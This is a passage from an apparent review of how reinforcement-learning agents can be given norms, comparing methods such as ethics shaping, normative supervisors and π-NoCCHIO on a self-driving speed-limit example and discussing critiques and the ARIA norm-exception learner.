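| Method | How it handles the emergency | How it handles the change near schools |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | Needs records of drivers in emergencies | Needs new records after drivers adapt, then retraining |
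| Inferred penalty | Speeds if the gain exceeds the penalty | Needs a separate penalty near schools, then retraining |
| Normative supervisor | A written permission overrides the limit | Needs an edited rule, but no retraining |
| Ethical reward | The ban covers only speeding without an emergency | Needs an edited norm and retraining |
| Ordered restraining bolts | Ranks arriving in time above the limit | Can switch an existing norm on or off |
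| π-NoCCHIO | "Emergency" defeats the limit | A user can force the limit to apply, but a new norm needs retraining |

Inferring a penalty from demonstrations is convenient because nobody has to write the exception. But a car that speeds because getting to hospital sooner is worth 20 points would also speed for a tip worth 20 points. A written exception can distinguish the two cases if somebody has defined "emergency" in terms the car can detect.

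A written exception switches the speed limit off for the whole emergency, so it doesn't stop the car from going faster than it needs to. If the designer instead ranks the limit below arriving in time, the limit stays in force and the car breaks it only as often as it must. But the designer then has to rank the norms correctly for every conflict the car might face.

The guarantees for written norms cover only the norms as written. They don't show that the car will recognize an emergency, or that the designer remembered every exception a sensible driver would make. But with written norms, if the car speeds when it shouldn't, an investigator can check which fact or rule was wrong. With ethics shaping, the investigator would find only that drivers in the records had often done the same.

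A written rule is the better source for the speed limit itself, because the law already states the number, many drivers exceed it, and emergencies are too rare for ordinary recordings to cover well. Demonstrations are more useful for choosing a speed below the limit, such as in rain or beside a row of parked cars. No law gives a figure for each of these situations, but drivers meet them every day. Drivers' behaviour is also better evidence in these situations, because a driver who goes too fast in the rain may be the one who crashes. It is weaker evidence when the harm falls mainly on others.

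### What moral philosophy would add

Knoks and Slavkovik argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that reinforcement-learning work on ethics largely ignores how philosophers describe moral judgements. Philosophers separate the overall verdict on an action from the reasons that contribute to it, whereas a single reward number gives only the verdict. For example, if you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning, you ought to save the child. Your promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you owe your friend an apology.

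They apply this to policy orchestration, whose inferred reward mixes the norm with the task. They conclude that nobody can properly call the policy's actions morally right or wrong, because no part of the system represents morality separately. This is a fair criticism of how explainable the agent's choices are, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves worse. Constraint inference partly addresses the criticism by learning the penalties separately from the task reward.

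Knoks and Slavkovik prefer later work by Rodriguez-Soto and others, which gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. Their main objection to it is that the ranking is fixed, whereas the importance of a reason depends on the situation. In the speed-limit case, a car that always ranked its passenger's health above the limit would speed past a school to get a minor injury treated sooner.

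Written norms don't always solve this problem, because a list of prohibitions also contains verdicts without reasons. π-NoCCHIO comes closer to solving it, since its arguments include considerations on both sides. But one argument simply defeats another, so the system can't represent a strong reason that is narrowly outweighed.

### Learning norms and then writing them down

A hybrid method could learn norms from behaviour and express them in a form that people can correct. Yang and colleagues did this by hand when they drew three principles from their recorded crossing games.

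Alcaraz describes two attempts to extract norms from observed behaviour automatically. Scheutz and Little use inverse reinforcement learning to derive obligations. Alcaraz objects that their method can't distinguish what people are obliged to do from what they find convenient. If people take the lift to the tenth floor, it may derive an obligation to do so. A reviewer could delete that rule, but checking a long list of such rules would take much of the effort that learning was supposed to save. Kadir and colleagues extract norms, then raise the Q-values of actions that comply. Their norms refer to particular states and actions, which would make them harder to review than a general rule.

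His own algorithm, ARIA, learns only the exceptions to a norm that a person supplies. It learns them from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments like those in π-NoCCHIO. For the speed limit, "emergency" might attack the limit and "near a school" might attack "emergency".

This could make bad habits easier to catch. If most drivers roll through stop signs when nobody is around, ARIA might list "empty crossroads" as an exception to stopping. A reviewer who knows the law could remove the exception before any agent learned from it.

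Alcaraz tested ARIA's accuracy on standard classification datasets and separately examined the explanations its graphs could provide. He evaluated π-NoCCHIO in the taxi world with norms and exceptions written by hand. He tested the two parts separately, so it is still unclear how well an agent would behave with exceptions that ARIA learned from people.
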